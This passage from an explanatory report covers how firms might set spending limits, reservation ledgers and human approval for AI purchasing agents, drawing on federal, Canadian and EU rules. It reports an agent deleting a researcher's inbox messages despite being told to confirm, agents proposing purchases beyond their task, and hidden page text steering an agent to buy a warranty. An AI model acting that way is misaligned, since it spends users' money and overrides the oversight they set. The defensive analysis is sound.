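p·d·u·x > c, which means x > c / (p·d·u)

Say a review takes three minutes of the office manager's time at $40 an hour, so c is $2. One purchase in 40 is a mistake (p = 0.025), the manager catches four mistakes out of five (d = 0.8), and the firm typically loses half the price of a mistaken purchase (u = 0.5). The threshold is then 2 / (0.025 × 0.8 × 0.5) = $200.

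The inputs in this illustration are invented and reproduce the firm's limit. A real firm would have to estimate its own, and the threshold is sensitive to them. For example, if the agent made a mistake on only one purchase in 200, the threshold would rise to $1,000.

A similar calculation can justify the owner's tier. Suppose the owner's review costs $1.25 more than the manager's because the owner's time is worth more, but catches 90% of mistakes instead of 80%. The owner should replace the manager when the additional savings exceed $1.25, which happens above 1.25 / (0.025 × 0.1 × 0.5) = $1,000. If the owner were no better than the manager at spotting mistakes, there would be no reason on these grounds to involve the owner at any price. (The owner may still want to know where the money is going.)

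Doubling either the price or the unrecoverable share doubles the value of a review. The next table keeps the other inputs fixed and gives four of the firm's purchases different unrecoverable shares, which are also invented.

| Purchase | Price | Unrecoverable share | Average saving from a review | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner, returnable for a fee | $85 | 0.10 | $0.17 | No |
| Nonrefundable conference ticket | $180 | 1.00 | $3.60 | Yes |
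| Desk chair with free returns | $640 | 0.05 | $0.64 | No |
| Laptop with a restocking fee | $1,900 | 0.15 | $5.70 | Yes |

The firm's rules get two of these wrong. They let the agent buy the conference ticket without approval but require the office manager's approval for the chair, when the ticket is the one that needs review. With these inputs, the threshold would be $100 for nonrefundable purchases and $2,000 for goods with free returns.

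The firm could therefore set separate limits for refundable and nonrefundable purchases. It would need reliable information about refunds and someone to return unwanted items, because a refundable purchase that nobody returns costs the firm as much as a nonrefundable one.

The formula leaves out the cost of waiting for approval, which belongs in c and could easily exceed $2 if a discount expires or someone has no chair. It also leaves out differences in the probability of a mistake, which is likely to be higher for a first order from an unfamiliar seller than for the tenth order of the same toner. A firm that put this probability at 10% for new sellers would want to review any order of $50 or more from them.

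Losses can also exceed the price. If the agent orders $180 of brochures with the wrong phone number and the firm mails them out, the damage is far more than $180, so u is in effect greater than 1. A price limit does little about such purchases. The firm would do better to list the kinds that need a person's approval, such as anything customers will see.

### The tiers in consumer products

Companies that let AI agents buy for consumers have adopted simpler arrangements, usually with two levels, in which the agent either buys alone up to a limit or needs the user's approval for each purchase.

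Under the controls that Visa (2026) announced with OpenAI, the user chooses the limits. Visa says in a separate article on the partnership that it enforces these controls itself. This is an advantage over writing the limit into the agent's instructions, because a confused or hijacked agent cannot override a limit that the payment network enforces.

PayBox, a wallet from the payments company MoonPay, connects to Claude or ChatGPT. Roberts (2026), in *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet*, reports that users can restrict it to purchases under $100 or require it to notify them before any purchase. Users fund the wallet from a bank account or with cryptocurrency, and the balance acts as a second limit because an agent cannot spend more than the wallet holds. Roberts found it unclear how PayBox would handle mistaken or fraudulent purchases, which a consumer would need to know to choose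 a limit using the formula above.

In October 2026, Walmart announced Agent Profiles in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), with a launch planned within a month. Each AI agent gets its own profile inside the customer's account, so its purchases appear separately from the customer's. The customer can approve every purchase or let the agent buy up to a limit, and Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples. Rijo (2026), in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, points out that Walmart does not specify whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. Over a 30-day month, a $200 limit could therefore allow $200 of spending if it applies per month or $6,000 if it applies per day, with no fixed total if it applies per order.

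On the same day, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, an agent that works in the background across a user's apps. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that the agent makes online purchases with the user's approval. In warrant terms, the agent has no spending authority of its own, and the user acts as contracting officer for each purchase.

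None of these descriptions mentions qualifications like the Air Force's. A Walmart customer will apparently be able to give a newly released agent the same limit as one that has shopped without trouble for a year. This seems fine for $50 of groceries, and the customer can turn the profile off at any time. But it would be a poor way to set limits for a firm that makes larger purchases from sellers who don't take returns.

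Visa expects trust to grow with experience. *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that the company expects people to approve most purchases at first. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, imagines that after a user has done this a thousand times, the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?"

A record of supervised purchases is a sensible basis for giving an agent more authority, though it is less sensible to have the agent request it. In the Air Force, a supervisor nominates the candidate and someone else makes the appointment. The firm could have the owner review the agent's record every few months and decide whether to change its limit, without prompting from the agent.

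### What would replace the test and the years

A current AI model could probably pass an open-book, multiple-choice test on purchasing rules, but the result would reveal little about whether it can handle purchases competently. When a person passes such a test after two years in a contracting office, it is reasonable to assume they also have ordinary competence the test does not measure. For example, they would notice if a printer quoted a price per hundred brochures instead of per thousand. An AI agent might cite the correct purchasing rule and still miss that error.

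The Air Force board's scenarios are a better model. The firm, or more realistically a provider or an independent tester, could give the agent purchasing tasks in mock shops and look at what it buys. The tasks could include:

- a product that comes in packs of twelve when the request was for twelve units
- a free trial that turns into a paid plan
- an order of $205 from a seller who offers to bill the delivery separately
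- a product page with hidden text that tells the agent to add a warranty

The tester could also borrow the two-point scoring by asking the agent which of the firm's rules allowed the purchase. An agent that bought the right thing but cited the wrong rule may have been lucky. The agent's answer is weaker evidence than a person's would be, because a model's explanation of a decision may not match how it was made.

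A test of 25 tasks would be too short. If the pass mark were 20 correct purchases, an agent that got one purchase in ten wrong would pass about 97% of the time, though its error rate is four times the one behind the firm's $200 limit. The test can be much longer, because software can attempt thousands of mock purchases overnight. The tester should also keep some of the tasks secret so that providers can't tune their agents to them. The Air Force similarly restricts access to its scenario questions.

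Mock shops will never include everything that real sellers do, so the firm also needs to supervise the agent on real purchases. These are the closest counterpart to the Air Force's years of experience. The agent would start with no authority to buy alone. The office manager would approve or correct each purchase and record the corrections, and the owner would raise the limit once the record was long enough.

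If an agent makes no mistakes in n purchases, the firm can be about 95% confident that the agent's true error rate is below 3/n. To be that confident of an error rate below 2.5%, the firm needs about 120 purchases in a row without a mistake, which takes six months at 20 purchases a month. With Forestell's thousand purchases, the firm could be equally confident of an error rate below 0.3%, but at the same pace they would take more than four years.

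Even then, the record only covers the kinds of purchases in it. A manager can learn little from 120 flawless orders of toner and paper about how the agent would choose a laptop or an insurance policy. The firm could let the agent reorder familiar supplies alone and require approval for everything else, much as the Air Force limits some warrants to particular functions. The record is also only as reliable as the supervision, because a purchase the manager wrongly approved looks the same as a good one.

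The biggest difference between an AI agent and a human officer is that the agent can change overnight. An Air Force officer with a warrant in good standing can move to another office without retaking the test, although the new office may hold the warrant back while the officer gets used to the work. Officers who pass the board for an unlimited warrant don't have to repeat it unless they lose the warrant for cause. These rules rest on the assumption that officers keep the abilities they had when they qualified.

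When a provider replaces the model behind an AI agent, the agent's purchasing behavior can change even if its name, account and signing key stay the same. The new model will often be better on average, but it may be worse at something the firm cares about, such as reading a seller's return policy. Six months of supervised purchases by the old model may therefore be poor evidence of how the new one will perform.

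If the agent had to start again from zero after each update, it would almost never earn any authority. A workable rule would tie the agent's limit to a particular model version and suspend the limit when the version changes. The Air Force already lets an appointing official suspend a warrant until the officer demonstrates proficiency, though it does this for poor performance. The firm could first test the new version on the mock purchases and on past requests with known right answers. If the new version did at least as well as the old one, it could get its $200 limit back after perhaps 20 supervised purchases instead of 120. Twenty purchases prove little by themselves, so the firm would be relying mostly on the tests.

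Some changes other than a new model should also trigger a retest, such as new instructions from the provider or access to a new set of shops. The firm can only respond to changes it knows about, so the provider would have to announce updates or let customers stay on an older version for a while.

A ten-person firm is unlikely to do much of this testing itself. It could rely on results from a provider or tester it trusts and check a few purchases of its own. Similarly, the Air Force does not have to repeat the test or the board when it issues a warrant to a new employee who was a contracting officer at another federal agency, provided the appointing official assesses the person's qualifications and records the reasons.

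Shared testing would save a lot of work, but it has a risk that human qualifications mostly lack. A blind spot that a test misses in an Air Force officer affects only that officer's decisions, but one missed in a model affects every firm that relied on the result, and a dishonest seller who discovers it can use it on all of them in the same week.

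## Running totals and reserved funds

A $200 limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total. The firm's AI agent could place fifty $180 orders in a month, each within its authority, and spend $9,000. This could happen without anyone hijacking the agent if it reordered toner every time it read a low-ink warning, even while the first order was still in the post.

The firm's $3,000 monthly cap exists for this case, but it works only if a person or system adds up the earlier purchases before each new one. A federal warrant doesn't include a running total either. The certificate alone would let an officer with a $350,000 warrant sign any number of $300,000 contracts. A separate body of law about how much money the agency has prevents this.

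### One purchase, from Congress to payment

Suppose an agency wants a telephone system that costs $40,000. *The Legal Framework*, a chapter of the treatise on federal spending law by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the money arrives in stages. Congress appropriates money for a purpose. OMB then apportions it, usually by quarter or by activity, so that the agency is less likely to run out partway through the year. The agency divides its share into allotments, each of which lets particular officials incur obligations up to some amount.

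An obligation is a definite commitment that makes the government legally liable to pay, now or later. The Antideficiency Act, which the Congressional Research Service traces to 1870, limits obligations as well as payments. Every amount in the table except the $40,000 price is invented.

| Stage | The telephone system | What the Antideficiency Act forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Congress gives the agency $2 million for the year | Obligating money before Congress appropriates it, unless a law allows this |
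| Apportionment | OMB releases $500,000 for the quarter | Obligating or spending more than the apportionment |
| Allotment | The agency gives a local office $100,000 | Exceeding the formal subdivisions in the agency's fund controls |
| Reservation | The office sets aside $40,000 while it chooses a seller | Nothing directly, since no seller has a promise yet |
| Obligation | The contracting officer confirms the funds and signs | Obligating more than the amount available |
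| Payment | A certifying officer checks that the payment is legal, and the government pays | Spending more than the amount available |

The rules on apportionments and allotments are in a separate section of the Act. According to GAO's *Budget Glossary* (2005), the Act also requires every agency to have a system of fund controls.

Paying a bill from an account that is short breaks the law, but GAO stresses that signing a contract without enough money in the account is also a violation, even before any bill arrives. In a case GAO decided in 1955, an agency with only $20,000 left to obligate committed the violation when it accepted a $40,000 offer for telephone equipment. Making only a small first payment doesn't avoid a violation either. In 1969 the Air Force tried to buy computer equipment it couldn't afford by making a down payment and spreading the rest over several years. GAO treated this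 as a sale on credit, which obligated more than the Air Force had.

GAO's *Obligation of Appropriations* (2006) distinguishes an obligation from the record of it. In one case, an agency stated in a letter that it had reserved money, and it recorded the amount as an obligation. GAO disagreed because the letter created no legal liability and the agency could still decide not to sign a contract. A valid obligation is still a debt even if nobody records it. GAO considers it equally improper to record too much or too little, since either mistake hides how much money is left.

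Running out of money doesn't necessarily release the government from its contracts. In *Ferris v. United States* (1892), the Army Corps of Engineers had stopped a contractor halfway through dredging a channel in the Delaware River because its funds had run out. The court said the shortage did not cancel the government's obligations, because a contractor who is one of several paid from a fund isn't responsible for knowing its balance. (The answer differs if Congress appropriated a specific amount for that contract.) The firm's suppliers can't see its monthly total either, so the firm could easily have to pay for purchases that exceed the cap.

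### How agencies lose count

Agencies must report violations of the Act to the President and Congress, with a copy to GAO. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) summarizes nine reports, using the agencies' own unaudited descriptions. In seven, the agency found no willful or knowing violation, and several of the nine describe ordinary failures to keep count.

The Army National Guard had the largest straightforward overspend. Units in the states, territories and Washington, D.C., could all obligate bonus money from one centrally managed account. The system that monitored the total was offline for a substantial part of fiscal years 2021 and 2022, but the units kept obligating. They exceeded the appropriation by $60 million in the first year and $42 million in the second. They overspent because they had no reliable way to tell when they had reached the limit,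 not because they were spending wildly. Both overruns were under 1% of the appropriation.

At the Board of Veterans Appeals, a payment service paid $372,876 in back pay before anyone checked that the account could cover it. The Export-Import Bank had a large enough appropriation, but not a large enough apportionment, for a loan of about $5 billion to a gas project in Mozambique. It had planned to approve the loan in the next fiscal year, but its board moved the approval to an earlier date.

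The cap itself can also be wrong. E&E News' *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress* reports that the 2025 funding listed for six offices in the Energy Department's budget documents did not match what Congress had appropriated. GAO said the department should report a violation if it had obligated or spent more than the appropriated amounts.

Between 1969 and 1972, the Navy overspent its personnel appropriation by nearly $110 million. GAO concluded that the basic cause was the Navy's organization, which spread the power to create obligations widely but left control of them to a central bureau. A small firm sets up the same arrangement if its AI agent buys all week and its office manager updates a spreadsheet on Friday.

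### The reservation rule

The firm needs four numbers to enforce its cap:

- S is the amount it has already spent this month
- R is the amount reserved for purchases still in progress
- p is the price of the proposed purchase
- C is the cap

The purchase may go ahead only if:

S + R + p ≤ C

The ledger must check this and add p to R in one indivisible step, so that no other request can be processed between the check and the update. If the purchase goes through, the ledger moves p from R to S. If the purchase fails, the ledger subtracts p from R.

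"Spent" has to include orders that sellers have accepted but the firm hasn't paid for. The brochures the agent ordered on March 3 belong in March's total, even though the money leaves the account in April. Otherwise the agent could reach the cap with card purchases and then order another $3,000 of goods on invoice.

Suppose the firm has spent $2,600 of its $3,000 when three copies of the agent each request $180 within the same second, one to restock the kitchen, one to order brochures and one to buy toner.

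| Request | Each copy reads the balance separately | Each copy must reserve first |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2,600 + $180 = $2,780, allowed | $2,600 + $0 + $180 = $2,780, allowed |
| Second | $2,600 + $180 = $2,780, allowed | $2,600 + $180 + $180 = $2,960, allowed |
| Third | $2,600 + $180 = $2,780, allowed | $2,600 + $360 + $180 = $3,140, refused |
| Month's total | $3,140 | $2,960 |

If funds aren't reserved, the firm exceeds its cap by $140 even though every copy calculates correctly. The overrun grows with the number of copies. If n copies each request p and all read the same balance, the overrun is n·p − (C − S). With ten copies, it would be $1,400.

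A reservation ledger that checks first and records later has the same flaw, since two copies can both pass the check before either records anything. The usual remedies are to have one program handle requests in turn, or to use a database that accepts an entry only if the new total stays within the limit. Neither remedy ranks purchases by importance, so in the example the toner may be refused because its request arrived a few milliseconds after the one for kitchen snacks.

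Human approval makes the problem worse because it lengthens the gap between check and purchase from milliseconds to hours. Suppose the firm has spent $2,200 and the agent asks the office manager at 10 a.m. to approve a $640 chair, which fits under the cap. By the time the manager approves it at 3 p.m., the agent has bought $180 of toner, and the chair would bring the total to $3,020, which is over the cap. Reserving the $640 before asking avoids this, but then the agent can't buy the toner until the manager decides. If the manager rejects the chair, the firm has gone without toner unnecessarily. A short deadline for approvals limits the delay.

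### Two designs for AI agents

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose a reservation ledger much like this one. They work for ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software. In their example, a company's AI agent may spend up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a month. Two $4,000 payment requests arrive together when only $5,000 of the month's budget remains. The ledger handles them in turn, reserving money for one and refusing the other.

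After reserving the money, the system issues a single-use credential for that exact transaction. It ties the credential to a digest, a short code derived from the payee, amount, currency and other details. Before sending the payment, software at the payment boundary recomputes the digest from the actual payment instruction. If the amount has changed, the digests won't match and the agent needs a new reservation. For purchases that need human approval, the system reserves the money in the ledger before requesting approval.

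The design also has a sensible rule for lost connections. If the agent submits a payment and gets no response, the system treats the outcome as unknown and must find out what happened before trying again. Retrying immediately could result in paying twice, and if the system released the reserved funds, the original payment might still go through without being counted.

*Provable Authority* describes an architecture but reports no tests. It also acknowledges that not all existing payment systems accept its credentials, so the controls would depend on separate integrations with banks and processors.

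*AESP*, the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (Wang, 2026), describes a budget system for agents that pay with digital currencies. The system checks each payment against limits for the past 24 hours, the past seven days and the calendar month, and reserves the amount against each limit in the same step. The shorter limits have a similar purpose to apportionment. With only a monthly limit, the firm's agent could spend $3,000 on January 31 and another $3,000 on February 1. Wang notes that a hijacked agent could still spend the rest of a day's budget in seconds.

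AESP counts reserved money as spent as soon as it returns a signed payment to the agent. It doesn't release the money even if the agent appears not to use the payment, because the agent could still send it later. This is stricter than letting reservations expire after a fixed time. If a ledger released a $180 reservation after 30 minutes and the shop accepted the order after 40, the purchase could push total spending over the cap.

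AESP also deals with a problem that Muruaga's spending ceilings leave open, which is that two sub-agents could plan to spend the same money. A sub-agent's limit comes out of its parent's remaining budget, and everything the sub-agent spends also counts against the parent. If the firm's agent has $1,000 left and a brochure sub-agent gets a limit of $400, the parent can spend only $600 itself. If the sub-agent then spends $150, the ledger debits both budgets. The parent's debit presumably comes out of the reserved $400, since otherwise the ledger would count the $150 twice.

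AESP allows a payment if any one of an agent's active policies permits it. If the owner added a temporary policy with a $5,000 monthly limit and forgot to remove the old $3,000 one, the higher limit would apply. The guarantees also depend on the agent being unable to sign payments outside the policy software or edit the stored totals.

Wang has built AESP as open-source software with 208 tests. The tests cover all eight policy checks, including the budget check, but Wang's list of tests does not mention simultaneous requests or debits to a parent's budget. Wang has planned a larger evaluation with 1,500 synthetic requests but has not reported results. AESP is therefore further along than the ChainIT ledger, but there is still no published evidence that its totals stay accurate when it handles many requests at once.

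### Where the rule strains

A refund should count toward the month of the purchase, even if the money arrives later. Suppose the firm returns a $640 chair in late January and the refund arrives on February 5. Adding it to February's budget would let the agent spend $3,640 that month instead of $3,000, so the refund should correct January's total and leave February's cap unchanged. Federal appropriations follow a similar rule. For five years after an appropriation expires, the agency can use what remains to pay or adjust old obligations, but not to incur new ones. If the refund arrives in the same month as the purchase, the ledger can restore the $640, but only once the money is back, since the shop may reject the return. The firm may also want a cap on gross purchases, because an agent that keeps buying and returning things can tie up a lot of cash while its net total stays near zero.

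Some sellers place a hold on the buyer's card that is larger than the expected charge, such as a $200 hold for a $120 van rental. Reserving the full $200 is safer in case the van comes back damaged, though it keeps $80 out of use until the final charge arrives. The ledger should then release the difference promptly. Every reservation should also be tied to a specific purchase. The Defense Acquisition University, by contrast, sent money to another agency for unspecified building repairs. Some of it had expired by the time projects came up, and using it for new work broke the law.

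Counting the full term of a recurring charge, rather than each payment, matters for the monthly cap as well as for who approves the purchase. Suppose the agent signs up for twenty software tools at $15 a month, each on a twelve-month term. Each costs $180 in total, so the agent can buy it without approval. If the ledger counts only the monthly charges, the tools use $300 of January's cap, although the firm has promised to pay $3,600. GAO treats a lease as an obligation for its full term, even if most of the rent isn't due yet and the lease can be canceled. If the ledger counted full terms in the same way, the agent would have to stop after sixteen tools. But it could then buy almost nothing else in January, even though the firm would have paid only $240. A separate annual cap for subscriptions would probably work better than counting them against the monthly one.

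Usage-based prices are harder to reserve funds for because someone else may decide how much the firm owes. AmeriCorps, the US national service program, had this problem with education awards for its participants. Its parent agency gave grants that allowed state commissions to fill a set number of places, and argued that it owed nothing until people enrolled. GAO decided that the obligation arose when the agency made the grants, because from then on others could create the debt without any further decision by the agency. The agency had promised more money than it had, so it suspended enrollment and asked Congress for more.

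If the firm's agent signs up for a service that answers the firm's phones at $2 a call, the bill depends on how many customers call. The agent could reserve $150 and ask the seller to stop at 75 calls unless the firm approves more. If the seller won't agree to a ceiling, no reservation can guarantee that the cost will stay under the cap, and a person should decide whether to accept the risk.

The rule fails altogether if there is no single ledger. An agent with a company card, a prepaid wallet and a shop account, each capped at $3,000, can spend $9,000. AESP has a similar problem because it keeps separate totals for each digital currency and doesn't convert between them. The firm could divide the $3,000 cap in advance, perhaps into $2,000 for the card, $700 for the wallet and $300 for the shop. This works like federal allotments and needs no communication between the accounts, but it can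 prevent the agent from using money that remains under the cap. An agent with $100 left in each account might be unable to buy a $150 lamp.

A shared ledger avoids the stranded money if every purchase passes through it, including the agent's email orders and anything staff buy under the same cap. The firm also has to decide what happens when the ledger is down. It could stop the agent from buying, which the National Guard's units did not do when their system failed. Or it could give each copy of the agent a $50 emergency allowance and subtract the total from the cap in advance.

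## Separating duties and requiring human approval

Suppose the firm receives a $190 invoice for a trade directory listing that nobody ordered. The AI agent both reads the inbox and pays the bills. The amount is under the $200 limit for a single payment and fits within the monthly limit, so neither limit stops the payment.

The firm needs someone other than the payer to confirm that it ordered and received the listing. Governments require this through separation of duties, which divides a purchase among different people so that no one can complete it alone.

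### Canada's five authorities

Two sections of Canada's *Financial Administration Act* (1985) show the basic division between committing money and paying it. Section 32, in its 2017 wording, forbids anyone to enter into a contract unless enough uncommitted money remains to cover what will fall due that fiscal year. Section 34 forbids payment until an authorized person certifies that the goods arrived and that the price matches the contract.

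The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's staff guide, *Supporting Notes* (2020), divides the whole process into five authorities. The table applies them to an invented order for four laptops.

| Step | Authority | Usual holder | What the holder checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to buy | Expenditure initiation | Manager with the budget | The office needs four laptops |
| Set money aside | Commitment (section 32) | Manager with the budget | Enough of the budget is left |
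| Sign the contract | Transaction | Manager or purchasing specialist | The contract follows the manager's decision |
| Confirm delivery | Certification (section 34) | Manager or specialist | Four laptops arrived at the agreed price |
| Pay | Payment (section 33) | Financial specialist | The charge is lawful and the appropriation covers it |

On any one purchase, one person must sign the contract, a second must certify delivery and a third must pay. Someone who could sign and certify could order laptops from a friend's company and certify that they arrived when they never did. Someone who could certify and pay could invent an invoice, certify it and send the money without any order having been placed.

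The second combination is probably the more dangerous, and the prosecution service treats it more strictly. An office too small to separate the other duties can use alternative controls if it documents them and consults a senior financial officer, but it may never let one person certify and pay for the same purchase. The Department of National Defence's *Control of Financial Signing Authorities* (2023) has similar separations but refers to limited exceptions for inexpensive, low-risk purchases.

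The manager who decided to buy the laptops may also certify their delivery, as long as someone else signed the contract. This makes sense because the manager knows what the office asked for. The rule is stricter for administrative staff, who can initiate purchases of up to $1,000 but may not certify the ones they initiate.

Separating duties does not help if the people involved collude, or if they all rely on the same wrong information. If the manager types 40 laptops instead of 4, the purchasing specialist can order 40, the certifier can count 40 and the financial specialist can pay for 40, each doing their job correctly.

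### The European Union's two officers

In the European Union, an authorizing officer approves spending and validates the costs, and an accounting officer makes the payments. Article 72 of the 2018 *Financial Regulation* makes their duties "segregated and mutually exclusive." The current version, *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2024/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), keeps an article on segregation of duties.

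The Canadian rule applies to each transaction, so in principle a person could certify one purchase and pay for another. The EU rule bars one person from holding both jobs. It also requires an internal auditor who holds neither job and whom nobody may instruct on how to do the audit.

Dividing the duties in a purchase can delay payment, and the European Union limits the delay. Most contracts have a 30-day deadline, which covers validation, authorization and payment together. The deadline is 60 days if payment depends on approval of a report, and 90 days if the work is also particularly complex to evaluate. The authorizing officer can suspend the deadline if the amount isn't due, documents are missing or the expense looks doubtful. Otherwise, most sellers are entitled to interest when payment is late.

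### Dividing the firm's purchases

With the right logins, an AI agent could do all five Canadian steps in under a minute. The firm could instead divide the $1,900 laptop purchase so that people handle some of the steps. An employee asks for the laptop, the ledger reserves the money, and the owner approves the order before the agent places it. When the laptop arrives, the employee confirms that it is the right model and works. The office manager then pays the invoice.

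The employee who has the laptop can confirm delivery better than the agent, which usually has only the courier's email as evidence. This step would also stop the fake directory listing, since nobody at the firm could say they had received it.

The firm can't always check delivery before paying an online shop. Under Section 34, if the contract requires payment in advance, the certifier confirms that the payment follows the contract. The firm would still want someone to report toner that never arrives.

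The EU approach suits software better than the Canadian one, because the firm can never give the agent the bank login. *Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in its design for ChainIT. The AI model can gather evidence and propose a payment, but it never gets the final authority to execute one. The payment software must reject any attempt to pay with the credential the model uses to make proposals. This is a vendor's design rather than a tested result, but the principle doesn't depend on the product.

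### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026. It lets the company's personal AI agents, called dots, make purchases for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes the steps:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, which creates a record of what the agent may buy.
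4. The payment network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.

Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details. The agent can find the product and fill in the order, but it can't pay until the user approves.

Like the limits that Visa enforces itself, this check doesn't rely on the agent following an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that started deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox even though the researcher had told it to confirm before acting.

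OpenAI expects that users will eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, categories or time periods, rather than approve each purchase (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

### The dispute over approving every purchase

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the check on every purchase as a new standard for secure payments by agents. The case for it is that an agent can misread a request or follow hidden instructions on a web page, and the moment before payment is the last point at which the purchase is easy to stop.

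Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that requiring human approval for every purchase will not last and should not. Wagman calls an agent that needs such approval "a faster checkout button, not an agent." The user still has to be available and pay attention each time, which is much of the work they hoped to hand over. The objection is stronger for businesses. Fortune (2026) describes a Mastercard plan in which a coffee shop authorizes an agent to buy a whole advertising campaign from web and ad providers. Approving each ad separately would defeat the purpose of delegating the campaign.

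Wagman would have users approve the agent's instructions rather than each transaction, through mandates that record the user's priorities and when the agent must ask. In Wagman's example, an agent planning a $5,000 family vacation books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, even though every payment is authorized.

The example partly supports the other side, because a parent who had to approve the flights might have noticed the dates. OpenAI and Wagman agree that agents should eventually buy without approval for each purchase, so they differ mainly on what must be in place first. How much the firm would lose by dropping approvals depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch.

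### How carefully people review

Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions; 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI reviewer let some actions through and asked the person about the rest. People in the third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money and three other kinds of action.

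The table shows how often people approved the extra actions when asked.

| Extra action | Approved every action | AI reviewer first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Phone call to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who reviewed every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones. That figure includes the phone call, which many people would welcome. Without it, the figure is 32%, which is still a lot for reviewers whose job is to stop unrequested actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each, and denied about 6% of the necessary actions.

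The third group did worst, though it had the most say over the rules. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they postponed most decisions and then approved two-thirds of the extra actions that came up. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but the study doesn't establish the reason. The comparison is weaker than a full randomized trial because Yan later recruited more people for this group only. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to how much they catch.

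The session took about 11 minutes and involved no real purchases. People may check a charge more carefully when it's on their own card. They may also become less careful after six months of routine approvals, which a single session can't measure.

Evidence from people using coding agents suggests that many do give up reviewing each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a technical command without making its effect on the files clear. The reports don't show how often agents cause problems, since people rarely write up a session that went well.

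*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. This is a problem for Visa's idea that an agent could offer to stop asking after a thousand approvals, because by then the user may be approving requests without reading them.

Refusals can be unclear too. One practitioner refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. If the office manager rejects a $640 chair as too expensive, the agent might come back with a $620 chair from another shop. The manager should be able to reject the purpose ("no new chairs this month") as well as the order.

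### What weak review does to the $200 limit

The firm's approval threshold assumed that a review costs $2 and catches 80% of mistakes. If reviewers catch only 40%, each review prevents half as much loss, so a purchase must be twice as expensive to justify it:

2 / (0.025 × 0.4 × 0.5) = $400

| Share of mistakes caught | Break-even price |
|---|---|
| 80% | $200 |
| 60%, as when Yan's participants approved every action | $267 |
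| 40% | $400 |
| 33%, as when they reviewed actions under their own rules | About $480 |

The threshold is higher because a three-minute review of this quality costs more than it saves on purchases below $400, not because a $390 purchase has become safer.

The result changes if people review quickly. Eight seconds of the office manager's time costs about 9 cents, so a glance that catches 60% of mistakes is worth it for any purchase above $12. This calculation leaves out the effect of frequent prompts on the manager's attention, so it may overstate the case for asking about everything.

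Suppose the firm makes $2,000 of large purchases and 20 small ones totaling $1,000 in a month. If the manager reviews only the large purchases and catches 80% of mistakes, the reviews prevent an expected loss of $20. If the manager also briefly checks the small ones, and the extra prompts reduce the catch rate to 60% for all purchases, the reviews prevent an expected loss of $22.50. The extra checks cost about $1.80 in the manager's time, so the firm gains 70 cents. If the catch rate falls to 50%, the firm is worse off than if the manager had reviewed only the large purchases.

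Improving the reviews would be better than continuing to raise the threshold. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether an action can be undone. For a purchase, the prompt could put "no refunds" next to the price. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a request to the earlier actions it builds on, instead of listing actions by time. The office manager could see there that a $250 software license is the fourth for the same tool.

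The owner could also measure the catch rate by occasionally submitting a wrong order, such as 12 boxes of paper when someone asked for 2, and blocking it if the manager approves it. A few tests a month won't produce a precise figure, but after a year the owner would know whether the rate is closer to 80% or 40%.

### A second AI model as the approver

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired. In Yan's study, Claude Sonnet 5 examined the 18 actions and flagged all 7 that went beyond the task, along with 3 of the 11 necessary ones. People then approved 46% of the extra actions it had flagged. The model flagged a larger share of these actions than people rejected, but the test was small, with only seven such actions, all scripted.

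Yan used the same model to sort software tools by what they can do, so that a rule such as "never delete" could apply to unfamiliar tools. In a simulation, sorting errors let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan concluded the system was not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

An AI reviewer counts as a second person only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. If two reviewers each miss 20% of mistakes independently, only 4% get past both. If they both miss the same ones, 20% get through, just as they would with one reviewer.

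Studies of AI models find that their errors overlap a lot:

- In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time on one set of tests. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models.
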